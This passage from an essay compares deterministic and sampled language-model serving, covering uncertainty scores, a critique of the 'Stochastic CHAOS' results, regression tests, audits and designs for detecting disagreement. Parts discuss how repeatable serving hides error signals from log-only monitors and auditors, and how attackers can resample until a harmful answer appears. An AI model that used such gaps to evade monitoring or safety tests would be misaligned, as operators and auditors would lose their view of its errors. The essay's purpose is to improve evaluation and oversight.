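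Combining several scores does not automatically solve the problem. The toolkit's ready-made combination averages the exact-match rate, the non-contradiction probability and the model's judgement of its own answer. If all the responses are identical, the exact-match rate is always 1 and the non-contradiction probability should be close to 1, so only the model's judgement can lower the average much. The companion paper, *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025), recommends adjusting the combination to each use and reports that an adjusted version typically outperforms the individual scores. An operator who did this on served answers would at least discover that two of the three scores barely change.

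So repeatable serving hides the error signal from a monitor that has only a log of the answers, and from an outside auditor whose requests go through the same cache as everyone else's, but not from a monitor that can query the model with sampling settings it chooses.

### The broader case against deterministic inference

Joshi and colleagues, who distinguished the three kinds of stability, make a much stronger claim in *Stochastic CHAOS*: "deterministic inference kills". A language model, they argue, is a distribution over answers. Reducing it to one answer per prompt hides its uncertainty, and also abilities, lines of reasoning and dangerous behaviour that appear only in other samples. They present results on five sets of tasks, each comparing one greedy output with several outputs sampled at a temperature of about 0.7:

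| Task | How they used the samples | Example result, greedy | Example result, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded language tests (GLUE) | Majority of 10 | GPT-4o keeps 75–84% of its original accuracy | 87–93% |
| Detecting sentiment and sarcasm | Majority of 16 | – | 8 to 22 points more accurate for most models |
| Summaries with detailed instructions | Best of 8 | Llama 3 meets all requirements in 48% of cases | 64% |
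| Reasoning problems | Success if any of 16 is right | DeepSeek-R1-Distill solves 67% | 82% |
| Harmful requests | Failure if any of 8 is harmful | Llama 3.1 8B fails on 6% | 32% |

It is unclear how many of these figures come from running real models. The caption of the reasoning table refers to "simulated values", the caption of the harmful-requests table refers to "our simulations", and another caption labels an accuracy graph a placeholder. Some results also conflict. The text suggests that Llama 3 8B gains about 20 points on sentiment from a vote, while a caption gives a gain of about 6. It is safer to read the figures as illustrations of the argument than as measurements.

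Even if every number were a real measurement, the tests would mostly compare one attempt with many. A reasoning problem counts as solved if any of 16 answers is right, but picking out that answer requires someone who already knows it. One of the three reasoning sets has only yes-or-no questions, and 16 coin flips would almost always include the correct reply. For the summaries, the program picked the best of eight using the same scores that defined success, one of which used a human-written reference summary. A user who receives a single sampled answer would get none of these benefits.

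The gains in classification are surprising for a different reason, since a vote over single-token labels should pick the same label as greedy decoding. Voting can do better only if the model writes something before the label or can express the same label in several ways. Joshi and colleagues suggest the second explanation.

The safety argument is more convincing because an attacker can try many times and keep the worst result. If each sample has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of 16 is harmful is about 15%. A test that checks only the greedy answer would miss this risk if that answer is safe. The danger comes from testing a model with greedy decoding but serving it with sampling. If users also receive only greedy answers, repeating the same request won't produce the harmful output, although rewording it might.

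The main objection is that Joshi and colleagues first distinguish random sampling from numerical variation, but later equate greedy decoding with the deterministic inference that batch-invariant software provides. Such software also works with sampling, so an experimenter could collect the same votes on a deterministic server by varying the seed. The tests are therefore evidence against judging a model by one greedy answer, not against deterministic serving.

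Zhang, Cai and Chen independently support that narrower point in *Beyond the Singular*. They argue that benchmarks which use deterministic generation or a single random sample give unreliable scores because they ignore the variation between samples. Developers who read such scores lose information about uncertainty too. But *Stochastic CHAOS* did not test whether a person or a monitor missed an error because a system gave the same answer each time.

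### Reasons to want repeatable answers

Joshi and colleagues call deterministic modes indispensable for debugging, regression tests and some kinds of training, but they object to making determinism the normal way to run a model.

A regression test checks that a change to a system has not broken something that used to work. Suppose a sampling model passes each of a developer's 100 tests 99% of the time. It will pass all 100 in only 37% of runs, even if nothing has changed, so the developer will waste time on chance failures. With fixed seeds and deterministic serving, a new failure means that something in the system has changed. Repeatable output also helps with debugging, because it is hard to find the cause of an error that disappears on the second attempt.

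In an audit, a bank or hospital may have to explain how its system came to give a particular answer months earlier. A stored copy proves what the answer was, but investigators may also want to rerun the request and see what happens if they change one detail. For this they need the same model, software and settings, plus the seed if the answer was sampled, but they do not need greedy decoding.

On-policy reinforcement learning can also combine deterministic software with sampling. In this kind of training, a model learns from text it has just generated. The method assumes that the copy in training gives each token the same probability as the copy that wrote the text. If the training and serving software add numbers in different orders, these probabilities differ slightly, and the model in effect learns from the output of a slightly different model. Deterministic software can remove this mismatch.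 The text is still usually sampled, because the model has to make different attempts before training can reward the better ones.

Of the reasons for repeatable serving, only equal treatment requires giving different people the same answer. Suppose 1,000 applicants with identical circumstances ask whether they qualify for a benefit, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70. With sampling, about 300 of them would be told "no" by chance, while with greedy decoding all of them would be told "yes". Greedy decoding is fairer, but if the correct answer is "no", the system has misled all 1,000 people, and its answers don't show that the model gave "no" a probability of 0.30. An operator concerned about equal treatment therefore has good reason both to fix the served answer and to measure disagreement separately.

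### One fixed answer, with samples in the background

An operator can serve repeatable answers and still detect disagreement by showing the user the greedy answer and sampling others that the user does not see. UQLM uses one original response and several additional ones, so it suits this setup as long as the additional ones are sampled.

The extra computation depends on which answers the operator checks. The table assumes 1,000 requests that cover 200 different questions, ten background samples per check, and answers of similar length:

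| Design | Answers the model generates |
|---|---|
| Greedy answers only | 1,000 |
| Ten samples for every request | 11,000 |
| Ten samples for the 20% of greedy answers with the lowest probability | 3,000 |
| A cache, with ten samples when a question first appears | 2,200 |

Sampling only for low-probability answers avoids most of the extra computation, but it leaves high-probability answers unchecked. With the cache, the operator stores the disagreement score with the answer and gives both to everyone who asks later. Checking still takes 11 times as much computation as a cache without checks, which would need only 200 answers. The score also goes out of date when the operator changes the model. For reasoning models, ten samples may take too much computation in any of these designs.

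If the system waits for the samples before it shows an answer, it can hold back a doubtful answer, but the user has to wait for the slowest sample even if the server generates them all at once. If it shows the greedy answer immediately and adds a warning later, the user may already have acted on the answer. The system can also check answers overnight and send the doubtful ones to a person, which works for reports and reference pages but not for a live conversation.

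It is less clear what the user should see. Warning users about every doubtful answer would raise many false alarms, and the results of *One vs. Many* suggest that these would turn some people away from correct answers. The same study gives a reason to show only one alternative. Lee and colleagues simulated AI systems that were right between 50% and 98% of the time and estimated that showing two passages helped comprehension at every accuracy level, while showing three tended to reduce it. These findings all rest on a single question about Nobel laureates, so an operator would need to test them on the system's own users.

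The warning can be as repeatable as the answer if the monitor uses a deterministic server and the same ten seeds every time. Everyone who asks question A would then see the same answer, that the theatre opened in 1911, and the same note that other attempts gave 1912, and an auditor could reproduce both.
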